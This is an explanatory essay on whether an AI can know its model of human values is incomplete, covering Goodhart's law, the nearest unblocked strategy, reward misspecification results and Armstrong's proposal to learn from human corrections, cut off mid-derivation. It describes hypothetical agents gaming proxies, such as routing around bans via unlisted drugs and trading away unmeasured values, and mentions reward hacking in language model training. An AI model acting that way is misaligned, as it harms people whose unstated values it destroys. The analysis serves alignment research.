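# Unknown unknowns in value specification: can an AI know that its model of human values is incomplete?

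## What is an unknown unknown in a specification of human values?

A value specification is any formal or written statement of what people want that developers build or train an AI to follow. It may be a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes with numbers), a list of prohibitions, or a long prose document such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic generally favours good judgment over strict rules, and wants the model to cope with situations that "rules might fail to anticipate".

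All these forms leave out some values, because people don't think of everything they value when they write their values down. An unknown unknown here is something people value that no hypothesis or variable in the AI's model represents. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, suggested that an AI might behave tolerably without finding the missing values, as long as it knows that some are missing and roughly how much is missing.

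### The proxy and the true values

In a gridworld (a simulated room made of squares) from Armstrong's post, a household robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of the living room. The owner is in a hurry, so the designers subtract one point for every step the robot takes before it reaches the cup. Under that rule alone, the best route is a straight line over anything on the floor, including a baby. The designers then add a penalty of 100 points for running over a baby, and the robot steers around the baby but crushes the vases. Armstrong comments that it turns out we valued the vases as well.

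Armstrong writes W for the proxy, which is the designers' best attempt at stating what they want, and U for the true values they were trying to state. In the living room, W counts steps and babies, while U also counts vases and some unknown number of other things. Leaving vases out of W has the same effect as writing "vases are worthless" into it, because a score that never changes when a vase breaks gives vases a weight of zero.

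In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a nearly identical case, in which a robot moves a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. They pointed out that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the others, so the robot will break the vase for even a tiny advantage. They also considered adding a penalty for each kind of damage, but doubted that anyone could list every kind in advance. For example, the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall.

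Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a broken vase as their example of an outcome that is detrimental but "hardly catastrophic", and they are right that leaving something out of a specification is not a disaster by itself. The example is useful here because it is simple enough to calculate with.

### Choosing and learning under uncertainty

W and U are both utility functions, which give each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an act could lead to several outcomes, the standard rule in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The sizes of the numbers therefore matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with the example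 of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes identically, with "dry and unencumbered" at the top and "wet" at the bottom, lead to opposite choices. An AI that knew people mind about vases, but not how much, would likewise be unable to tell which act to choose.

The robot can now take one of two routes. The straight route takes six steps and breaks a vase, while the way round takes ten steps and breaks nothing. The designers were unsure whether a broken vase matters, so they gave the robot two candidate utility functions, one with no penalty for breaking the vase and one that subtracts ten points. This set of candidates is the hypothesis space. The probabilities the robot starts with are its prior, say 0.8 for no penalty and 0.2 for the ten-point penalty. The straight route then has an expected utility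 of −6 − (0.2 × 10) = −8, compared with −10 for the way round, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

Before the next errand the robot sees the owner lift one of the vases onto a high shelf. Suppose an owner who values vases does this nine times in ten, and an owner who does not care about them does it three times in ten, perhaps to clear the table. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probability the robot should hold after the observation:

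P(vases matter | shelf) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The straight route is now worth about −10.3, so the robot walks around. To learn this without being told that vases matter, it needed only a hypothesis that they might and an observation that was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival.

### Goodhart's law and the nearest unblocked strategy

A proxy can work well for a long time before anyone notices its gaps. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it "for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" more loosely to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal when someone optimizes the measure strongly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

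- Regressional: the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure usually owes part of its score to the measure's error.
- Extremal: strong optimization leads into unusual situations, where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them and nobody learns anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as in the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

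The vases are mostly an extremal case. While the robot plans badly and keeps to the open floor, "few steps and no injured baby" describes a good errand fairly well. A better planner finds a route through the vases that the designers never saw when they chose W. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of today's systems, describes the same pattern in language model training. Early on, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

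Armstrong distinguishes an AI's proxy from the ordinary Goodhart problem. A company's owners reward a manager by share price because success is hard to measure, and because the manager has other goals and needs checking. With an AI, success is hard even to define, and the AI's goal is whatever its designers put in. The designers can therefore include their doubts about W along with W itself, which would be foolish with a manager.

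Designers more often think first of a patch. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why patches disappoint. If X is the best-scoring act and the designers add a penalty that rules it out, the next-best act is likely to be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty. In the entry's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. When the programmers penalize giving people heroin, the best plan becomes giving them cocaine. When they penalize every listed drug, the best plan becomes researching an unlisted one. In later versions, the AI pays humans to administer heroin, or runs an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a household example, in which a cleaning robot is banned from breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and so on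 through the colours.

Arbital lists three conditions for this pattern: the AI searches for means to an end, it searches a domain too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours of X, and it lacks a complete definition of what is valuable there. The pattern doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, because a designer can inspect all nine squares, but it can arise in a living room, where there are too many possibilities to check. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital's entry that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize a stated goal minus some ad hoc penalties, so the difficulty mainly counts against one kind of design. He has a point, and a document like Anthropic's suggests that developers have looked for something better than a list of bans. But Christiano's comment extends the complaint to ad hoc proxies of every sort, and a value that nobody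 thought of would still be missing from a specification in a different format.

Treating patches as examples is more promising. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer "Don't imprison small children" from "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings". An AI that generalized this well would have far fewer gaps, but it would still need a way to tell how many remained.

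### Three ways of not knowing about vases

The robot with two candidate utility functions had a known unknown, a question about human values that its model included but the robot could not yet answer. It changed its route after one glimpse of the owner and the shelf.

Now suppose the model leaves out the vase. The designers are unsure only about babies, so they give the robot three candidates, in which it loses 50, 100 or 1,000 points for running over a baby. None of the candidates includes vases, so when the owner lifts the vase onto the shelf, that observation has the same probability under all three, say 0.5. The 0.5 appears in the numerator of Bayes' theorem and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the posterior equals the prior. The straight route, which avoids the baby, is worth −6 under each candidate and therefore −6 on average, whatever probabilities the designers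 assign.

This is an unknown unknown, and adding probabilities over the existing variables cannot capture it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states that the possibilities under consideration must be jointly exhaustive, meaning that at least one of them holds, and that their probabilities must sum to one. The robot's possibilities are not exhaustive, because it has assigned all its probability to three functions that are all wrong. Statisticians call the assumption that at least one hypothesis is correct realizability. The robot may even learn something false. If an owner moves a vase out of a baby's reach, a robot whose model omits vases will treat this as evidence that the owner cares a great deal about the baby, and will shift probability towards 1,000.

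Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's post, described a similar case in which the designers assign a value of zero to a kind of computation that is in fact very bad, and forget to include any uncertainty about it. The variable exists, but the AI is certain of the wrong value. It will not learn the right one, because it gives every other value zero probability, and evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis "unless it is zero to begin with", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The AI therefore behaves as if the variable were missing. The repair is different, though, since Dai's designers have to add uncertainty about one number, while the robot's designers have to add a concept.

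Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give some idea of how the difference affects training. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward), and then scored the agents on the true reward. Four of the proxies had the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, and one of these made the true reward fall. The other five replaced an ingredient, left one out or measured it in too narrow an area, and four of these made the true reward fall. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rate. One of the omissions was in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger models learned to impose restrictions early, before the public could see much sign of infection. That kept both hospital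 load and average restrictions low, but would have had a high political cost. The researchers knew about this cost, but the agent's reward could not register it. Whether a value is an unknown unknown depends on what the AI's model can represent, not on what its designers could have told it.

A model can also be missing a kind of preference rather than an object. If a robot finds an unfamiliar item on the floor and its model already has a variable for how much people value that item, the item's value is only a known unknown. But Armstrong mentions that people might be content as long as one object of a type survives, or might value some objects only in pairs. A model that assigns each object its own value cannot represent either preference, however uncertain it is about those values.

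Armstrong calls the remaining state fuzziness. Suppose the owner has a cracked vase from an aunt and has never considered whether it matters. The owner would say to throw it away if asked during a clear-out, but to keep it if asked while looking through family photographs. The robot could know both facts and still have no answer, because there is none yet. Armstrong says fuzziness remains even after "knowing absolutely everything about the universe, about logic, and about human brains". Someone has to decide where to draw the boundary, and he expects the AI to do some of the deciding, much as an image classifier draws a boundary between cats and dogs that no human could write down.

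Not every framework allows for this. Marklund and colleagues assume that people could specify their own preferences given enough time, so all doubt about the true reward is "specification uncertainty", which remains only because nobody has yet done the work of specifying it. On that assumption, the owner's view of the cracked vase already exists and only needs to be written down. This simplifies the mathematics because there is a single U to be right or wrong about. Armstrong does not assume that people know their utility function, or that watching them for long enough would converge on one. If he is right, part of the distance between W and U is not missing information, and an AI that treats it as missing information will wait for facts it can never get.

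### Knowing that something is missing, and how much

Armstrong doesn't ask the AI to resolve the uncertainty that nobody has articulated. He asks only that it recognize this uncertainty and have a "good-enough estimate" of its size. These are separate demands, because an AI could be sure that its model of human values has gaps without knowing whether they are trivial or enormous.

The living room example shows what "good enough" could mean. The robot has no variable for the vase, and it values the straight route at −6 and the detour at −10. Suppose it subtracts an allowance from the straight route's value for harm its model does not represent (call this allowance its residual uncertainty). Any allowance above four points makes the robot take the detour, so the estimate can be crude: five works as well as fifty. But it cannot be arbitrarily high, because a robot that subtracts fifty points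 for everything it fails to recognize will also make long detours round harmless objects such as sheets of newspaper.

The sum also shows a difficulty with the first demand. An allowance changes the robot's choice only if it falls more heavily on one route than on the other. If the robot subtracts five points from both because its model is incomplete, −11 still beats −15 and it goes through the vase. To do better, it needs some idea of where the unrepresented harm is likely to lie, which means already knowing something about the values it lacks. Armstrong suggested a "maximal model", rich enough to contain all human uncertainty about values, including the uncertainty nobody has yet put into words, though he acknowledged that some of it might not fit.

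## Why does it matter that one value is left out?

The robot in the living room broke one vase, which most owners could accept. The damage can be much larger when the missing value competes for space, money or time with the values the robot represents. A capable robot will then keep giving up the missing value to gain more of the others until none of it is left. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens and when it does harm.

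### What happens to the attribute nobody mentioned

Their model describes the world as a list of numerical attributes, and people always prefer more of each. True utility U depends on all the attributes, while the proxy depends on only some. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. All the attributes also count towards a shared limit, so lowering any one makes room to raise another.

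Under these conditions, if the robot optimizes the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed room to raise an attribute the proxy does count. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not yet have maximized it. This holds however much people care about the unmentioned attribute.

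The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. People care about happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either takes up twice as much room as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. Say the world starts with three units of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units of room. The robot might then go through these states:

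| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Robot fills the spare room | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Robot trades away one unit of beauty | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Robot trades away a second | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Robot trades away the third | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step is a real improvement. After that the trades get steadily worse, and giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. The best possible state has about 3.32 units of each and is worth 6.64, but the robot goes past it because every trade still raises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

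### Does true utility have to fall?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that reducing an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose the constraint were x + y ≤ 5, true utility were x + 2y, and the proxy counted only y. Each unit of x the robot gave up would allow one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so people would want the robot to reduce x to its minimum, as it does.

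Their main theorem rules out such cases with a condition called compactness. The condition applies to the set of all states that satisfy the constraint (ignoring the floors) and have at least a given level of utility. This set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If the set is compact for every level of utility, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Neth's example meets the condition. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would gain another 0.07 units of happiness by lowering it that far, and true utility would drop to about −5.7.

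Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso about floors. If the world starts with two units of each attribute, the same robot raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't go below zero. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can fail under those functions too. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today's. Starting with three units of each attribute meets this condition, but starting with two does not. When the condition holds, it follows directly that fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they were.

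Actual Balance seems to me the more useful condition for Armstrong's proposal, because one can believe it without being able to name the attribute.

An AI could have good reason to think that the present world contains many things people would miss, even without a list of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. The robot can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, or people can replace the proxy as the world changes. Neth replies that choosing the right replacement requires knowing how much each attribute matters in each state, and designers who could measure that would hardly need a proxy. An attribute nobody has thought of is even harder to protect, since the robot could protect it only by changing everything as little as possible.

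### Proxies that include every attribute

Leaving attributes out is only one way to simplify. Neth points out that designers who know that happiness and beauty both matter, but not how much, might just add them up with equal weights. Neth mentions this as a limit of the model but still thinks incomplete proxies are worth studying. The same problem can arise after a designer discovers a missing value and adds it, because they still have to decide how much weight to give it.

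Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, took up Neth's point and asked whether a proxy that includes everything is safe. They first define an optimizer as any procedure that takes a target function, a starting probability distribution over states of the world and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution stays the same. Raising k never lowers the expected value of the target, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum. Their standard example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × target value) and rescales the results to sum to one.

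A proxy W is then η-catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, ends up with an expected true utility of η or less as k grows. It is catastrophic without qualification if true utility goes to its lowest possible value. This definition is strict because a single optimizer that avoids the bad outcome disqualifies W.

Now suppose W rises with every attribute that people care about but trades them off at different rates than people do. Cross and colleagues proved that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is worth η or less to people. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some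 proxy that rises with both attributes has its maximum there.

In the example of happiness and beauty, the weights have to be badly wrong before this happens. If the proxy gives beauty half its proper weight, the robot stops at 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. That state is worth 6.47, only 0.17 less than the best. If the proxy gives beauty a twentieth of its proper weight, the robot trades all the beauty away, as it would if the designers had left beauty out. A rough estimate of the weight therefore avoids most of the loss here, which is encouraging for Armstrong's idea of a good-enough estimate. But including beauty in the model doesn't help if its weight is far too low.

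### Rare errors and large losses

Another of Cross and colleagues' models has no attributes and measures only how often W and U disagree. The world has a finite number of states N, each with a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that W differs from U in at most a fraction β of them. If people consider some states better than others and none perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test whenever β is at least 1/N, that is, whenever W may differ from U in even one state. One such proxy matches U everywhere except in the worst state, which it gives a value of 1.

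The situation is slightly better if people regard some states as perfect, with a value of 1. A catastrophic proxy then has to rate every perfect state too low and a terrible one too high. When U takes at least three different values, such a proxy can pass only if β is at least (P + 1)/N, where P is the number of perfect states.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that sets two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

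| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three settings out of four. If all four start out equally likely, the expected value to people is 0.50. Under the Boltzmann optimizer it falls to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50, although the AI is still wrong about only one setting in four.

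A junction with 20 switches has just over a million settings. If the AI is wrong about only one of them, a tester who tries a thousand at random will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. But the error's rarity gives little protection against a strong optimizer. Suppose every setting except the crash is worth 0.9 to both people and the AI. With four settings, the Boltzmann optimizer gives the crash a probability of one half at about k = 11. With a million settings, the figure is about k = 139. The error is some 260,000 times rarer, but the optimizer finds it just as often with only about 13 times as much optimizing power.

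The problem remains in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues considered a test that requires W and U to differ only rarely by more than a small tolerance, and proved that a catastrophic proxy can pass however strict the test is. The proxy follows U closely almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst state, thin enough for random sampling to miss.

A measure of how much is missing therefore has to cover the size of the model's errors as well as their frequency. A limit on the largest error would be more useful than a frequency alone. If W and U never differ by more than ε in any state, the state with the highest W is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, since W can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. In the railway example the largest error is 1, the whole width of the scale, so this limit guarantees nothing. To set its residual uncertainty sensibly, an AI needs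 to know how large its errors might be in the states it is steering towards, which it can't learn from even a good estimate of how often new values turn up.

### From possible to likely

A proof that a catastrophic proxy exists doesn't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural", and they expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the odds would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. They consider one that favours simple functions, but the answer would then depend heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Their results also describe what happens as optimizing power grows without limit, which some designs deliberately avoid. Quantilizers, for example, pick from among the better actions instead of choosing the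 very best.

An omitted attribute is more worrying in this respect because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every proxy that leaves the attribute out. If the theorem's conditions hold, the problem does not depend on an unlucky choice of proxy. It is unclear whether those conditions hold, and in particular whether the missing value competes with the others for resources.

Experiments suggest that ordinary losses are common. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowers true performance, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. Pan and colleagues also found that optimizing faulty proxies often lowered true performance. We can't infer from either result how often the loss would be catastrophic.

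### Suboptimal, harmful and catastrophic

For that we need a scale. Marklund and colleagues object to defining catastrophe as the worst possible outcome, as Cross and colleagues do, because only a malicious AI would aim for that. The usual worry is about an AI that pursues some other goal and does terrible damage along the way. They propose two reference points instead. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events that had nothing to do with their preferences. (Formally, it is the value of the trajectory distribution with the shortest description, drawn independently of what people want.) Performance V is η-catastrophic if

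V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal),

where η is now a fraction between 0 and 1 and no longer a level of utility.

They explain the difference with the building game Minecraft. A player with a phobia of spiders has spent a long time building a city. In the baseline, the city keeps improving. The orthogonal outcome might be a world of randomly placed blocks with no city. The worst case, which nobody would get by accident, is a city in which every building looks like a giant spider.

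On this scale, the robot that started with three units each of happiness and beauty did harm, since it lowered true utility from 6 to 4.25. If we take 0 as the orthogonal value, people lost about 29 per cent of what they had. The robot that started with two units of each reached the same final state, which was far from the best available but still better than leaving things alone. Results that measure only the distance from the optimum would be the same for both robots.

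Marklund and colleagues take all these averages over the designers' specification uncertainty about their own preferences. V therefore rates a method of building AIs, not one particular AI. A ruinous proxy counts against the method in proportion to the probability that the method produces it, which the existence theorems leave out.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tried to measure the gap in bits of information. It derived a minimum number of bits that a proxy must carry about people's true preferences for a very capable agent to optimize the proxy safely. The paper used a definition of catastrophe that the researchers now consider problematic. The minimum is a product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those an agent with an arbitrary goal would bring about. The other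 grows as each particular outcome becomes harder to attain, because the proxy then has to cover more alternatives.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the term for an agent with an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome is within reach in only one environment in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly the text of a short novel, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues think realistic numbers are far more extreme. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which isn't true of people's preferences. Someone who minds about one vase usually minds about the next.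 The researchers also analysed a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argued that the requirement could remain just as large.

They also proved that if designers limit how hard an agent optimizes, even a proxy carrying very little information can leave people better off than an agent with no information would. The robot in Neth's example likewise did some good at first, when it filled the spare room without affecting beauty.

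## How could an AI learn from corrections that people underestimate what they left out?

An AI that uses a proxy for human values does less harm if it knows how far to trust the proxy. Armstrong's 2019 post describes how an AI might learn this by watching the people who wrote the proxy, since they keep discovering things they forgot to include and underestimating how many remain.

### An instruction as an example

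Armstrong would replace a patch such as "avoid X" with "I am telling you to avoid X". The robot then treats the instruction as evidence about what people mind, while allowing for the narrow view and predictable mistakes of the person who gave it.

Armstrong compares defining friendliness with image recognition. A badly designed classifier could take "dog" to mean anything almost identical to one of its training photos, and "cat" to mean everything else. Working classifiers treat the photos as examples of a broader category with blurred edges. Armstrong asks whether an AI could form a decent concept of friendliness in the same way, from people's attempts to define it.

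In symbols, the AI's target is

V = W + Δ,

where Δ is the difference between W and the true values U. The AI doesn't know Δ, so it assigns probabilities to what Δ might be and picks the act with the highest expected V. The average of Δ for a given act is the allowance the AI makes for whatever W leaves out.

In the gridworld, the robot can make this allowance larger for some routes than for others, because it already knows that the harm comes from crushing things. The floor holds six types of object of unknown value. People label a few examples, and the robot generalizes from them that people typically value about one object in six, and value it a tenth as much as a baby. The robot therefore loses 10 points for crushing a valued object, and an average of 10/6, or about 1.67 points, for crushing an unfamiliar one. The best route in Armstrong's grid loses nine points for time and crushes two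 objects, which gives an expected reward of −9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.33. The robot now has a reason to avoid some of the objects, even though it still doesn't know which ones matter.

### Estimates and hindsight

All this depends on the figure of one in six, which people may get wrong. Armstrong supposes that in hindsight they value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve, then raise it to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many things. After hearing repeatedly that they underestimate what they will mind in hindsight, they raise it to one in six and stop there. The robot can see that this is still too low, so it uses one in three instead. In a room full of new objects, it will then risk crushing only one.

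People make a similar mistake when they estimate how long a job will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 2002 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group of people when they expected to finish their Christmas shopping, and on average they said four days before Christmas. A second group first described in detail where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. The usual way to correct for the fallacy is to take the outside view, which means ignoring the details of the plan and looking at how long similar projects took. Armstrong points out that knowing about the fallacy isn't enough, because people still underestimate when they try to allow for it. His robot takes an outside view of its owners by recording their first estimates, their corrections, their attempts to allow for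 earlier corrections, and the failure of those attempts.

Armstrong doesn't give the calculation that takes the robot to one in three. The robot has to compare the three earlier estimates with what people say afterwards about the objects it crushed. The denominators of those estimates happen to fall by three each time, so continuing the pattern would also give one in three, but the next step would give one in zero.

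Suppose, to use invented figures, that the robot has crushed 60 unfamiliar objects and its owners regretted losing 20 of them. The robot can estimate from that record that one in three unfamiliar objects matters, so it could ignore the owners' estimates. Those estimates become useful in a place where it has no record, such as the garden shed. If the owners say that one in ten things there matters, and their first estimates elsewhere were about a quarter of the hindsight figure, the robot should assume that about four in ten do.

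This is also the weakest step. The owners may know their tools much better than their ornaments, in which case the robot will be too cautious in the shed. Someone taking an outside view of a building project has the same trouble deciding which past projects are similar. The robot also builds its record of corrections by breaking things, which is tolerable when the mistakes break vases but would not be if they harmed babies.

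### How the estimate changes the route

A simpler room, also invented, shows how accurate the estimate has to be. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each valued object it crushes. It can take 6 steps and crush three objects, 9 steps and crush one, or 14 steps and crush none. If p is the proportion of objects that people value, the expected losses are 6 + 30p, 9 + 10p and 14 points.

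| Proportion valued | 6 steps, 3 crushed | 9 steps, 1 crushed | 14 steps, none crushed | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in twelve | 8.50 | 9.83 | 14 | the short route |
| One in six | 11.00 | 10.67 | 14 | the middle route |
| One in three | 16.00 | 12.33 | 14 | the middle route |
| Two in three | 26.00 | 15.67 | 14 | the long route |

The short and middle routes are equally good at p = 0.15, and the middle and long routes are equally good at p = 0.5. The middle route is best for any estimate between those values. Raising the estimate from one in six to one in three therefore doesn't change the robot's route in this room, although the same correction does change its route in Armstrong's grid.

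If the true proportion is one in three, a robot that believes it is one in twelve takes the short route and loses an average of 3.67 points compared with the best choice. A robot that believes it is two in three takes the long route and loses 1.67. The loss from overestimating here is at most the penalty for the extra steps on the safest route, while the loss from underestimating grows with the value of what the robot crushes. Some overestimation is therefore a reasonable mistake if a safe route exists.

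Being unsure about p makes this robot more careful only when it raises the robot's average estimate of p, because the losses depend only on that average. For example, if the robot thinks p is equally likely to be one in six or one in two, it behaves exactly as it would if it were certain that p was one in three.

### From one unknown proportion to unknown types of uncertainty

Armstrong generalizes the example into a procedure with four steps:

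1. Give the AI W, the current best estimate of U.
2. Add whatever doubts people already have about W.
3. Let the AI work out, from what people do afterwards, whether they stated those doubts accurately, and correct them if they didn't.
4. Go through steps 2 and 3 again for other kinds of uncertainty.

The gridworld covers the first three steps for a single uncertainty, the proportion of objects that people value. The fourth is much harder, because some preferences depend on several objects at once. Take two candlesticks that are worth 10 points together, and three owners who care about them in different ways:

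| What the owner wants | Loss when the first breaks | Loss when the second breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Each candlestick for itself | 5 | 5 |
| A matching pair | 10 | 0 |
| At least one candlestick | 0 | 10 |

If the robot breaks both candlesticks, every owner loses an average of five points for each. A robot that tracks only the average can't distinguish the owners, so it will predict a loss of five points for the next breakage in each house. It will be wrong in the second and third houses whatever proportion it learns, because the loss depends on what has already broken and its model has no term for that.

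Once somebody has thought of pairs, the designers can add such a term and the AI can learn its size from examples. Armstrong is more concerned with the time before anybody has had the idea. His example is the idea that "human value is fragile", meaning roughly that losing one part of what people value could ruin a future that kept all the rest. Someone with this idea can estimate how complex human values are, and an AI could then learn how far off such estimates tend to be. But the idea is fairly recent. Before it, people had no estimate, not even a poor one, because it hadn't occurred to them that there was anything to estimate.

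An AI can correct people's errors about a quantity only if its model contains that quantity. It will find some missing quantities itself by noticing patterns that people overlooked. Armstrong argues that to allow for all of them, it needs the maximal model, which would have to contain all human models of values and all human uncertainty about them. The AI would have to be able to represent all of this even if it never resolved any of the uncertainty, and representing it seems to be most of the difficulty.

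Armstrong tests the idea against three concepts he had developed in his own research, including "siren worlds", futures that look wonderful on inspection but are terrible. Each discovery made him more uncertain because it showed how much work remained, although in theory it should have moved W closer to U and reduced his uncertainty. An AI watching him would have had to anticipate this, but the three concepts differed so much in type that experience with one would have helped little with the next.

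He also admits that some human uncertainty may not fit into the AI's model of Δ at all. He had argued elsewhere that there could be no "indescribable hellworld", a terrible world whose faults nobody could explain to us, but he thinks uncertainty that escapes the model is far more likely to exist. He still concludes that no Goodhart problem will remain if people account properly for all their uncertainty. That may be true, but the possibility that some uncertainty won't fit the model is a good reason to doubt that anyone can account for all of it.

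### Wei Dai's questions

Wei Dai asked in the comments what the designers would give the AI. He wanted to know whether W was a single utility function, and whether the encoded uncertainty was a probability distribution over U, U − W, or something else.

The second question matters because utility functions have no natural scale. Doubling every number in W leaves the AI's choices unchanged, but it changes U − W. In the earlier living room example, the straight route scored −6 and the detour −10. Subtracting five points for unrepresented harm lowered the straight route to −11, so the robot took the detour. If the designers double W, the scores become −12 and −20. Subtracting the same five points now lowers the straight route only to −17, which is still better than the detour, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. Armstrong acknowledged this later in 2019 in *All I know is Goodhart*, which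 treats U and the proxy as functions with fixed numbers because the difference between two sets of preferences is otherwise not well defined.

John Maxwell, another commenter, suggested avoiding an explicit W. The designers could give the AI examples of human preferences, labelled with probabilities instead of yes or no, and the AI could ask about the cases it would learn most from. Armstrong agreed that this could work. His main worry was that people would make mistakes about situations unlike the examples, including in their instructions for handling such situations.

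Dai's hardest question, about step 3, was how the AI could ever deduce the designers' mistake if they were certain of a wrong value, as with the computation they scored at zero. Dai wondered whether the AI would need a "meta-prior", a second set of probabilities about whether the designers had encoded their uncertainty correctly. The gridworld doesn't raise this problem, because its robot initially treats every proportion from none to all as possible, including the right one. A meta-prior would help with the computation only if it gave some probability to that mistake or to a class of mistakes that included it. The designers would then have to worry about what they had left out of the meta-prior.

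Armstrong didn't answer this directly. He replied that the last part of the post was "more aspirational" and that his main point was that Goodhart's law can be defeated in certain circumstances. He wanted an AI that avoids maximizing something narrow, is uncertain enough to include a decent U among its candidates, and "doesn't behave too badly", rather than one that works out the best U. Dai doubted that even this was safe without a separate way to correct the AI. Abram Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian uncertainty does not fully defeat Goodhart's law.

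### What an AI gains from one warning

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers a much smaller problem, in which an AI knows that W is wrong but knows nothing else about the error. If every possible error Δ is exactly as likely as its opposite, −Δ, the average error is zero, and the AI maximizes W as if W were perfect.

But people who cite Goodhart's law usually mean something stronger, which is that maximizing the proxy makes things worse. Armstrong writes this as an inequality. If π₀ is some default policy and π* is the policy that maximizes W, then

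E(U | π₀) > E(U | π*).

Substituting W + Δ for U and rearranging gives

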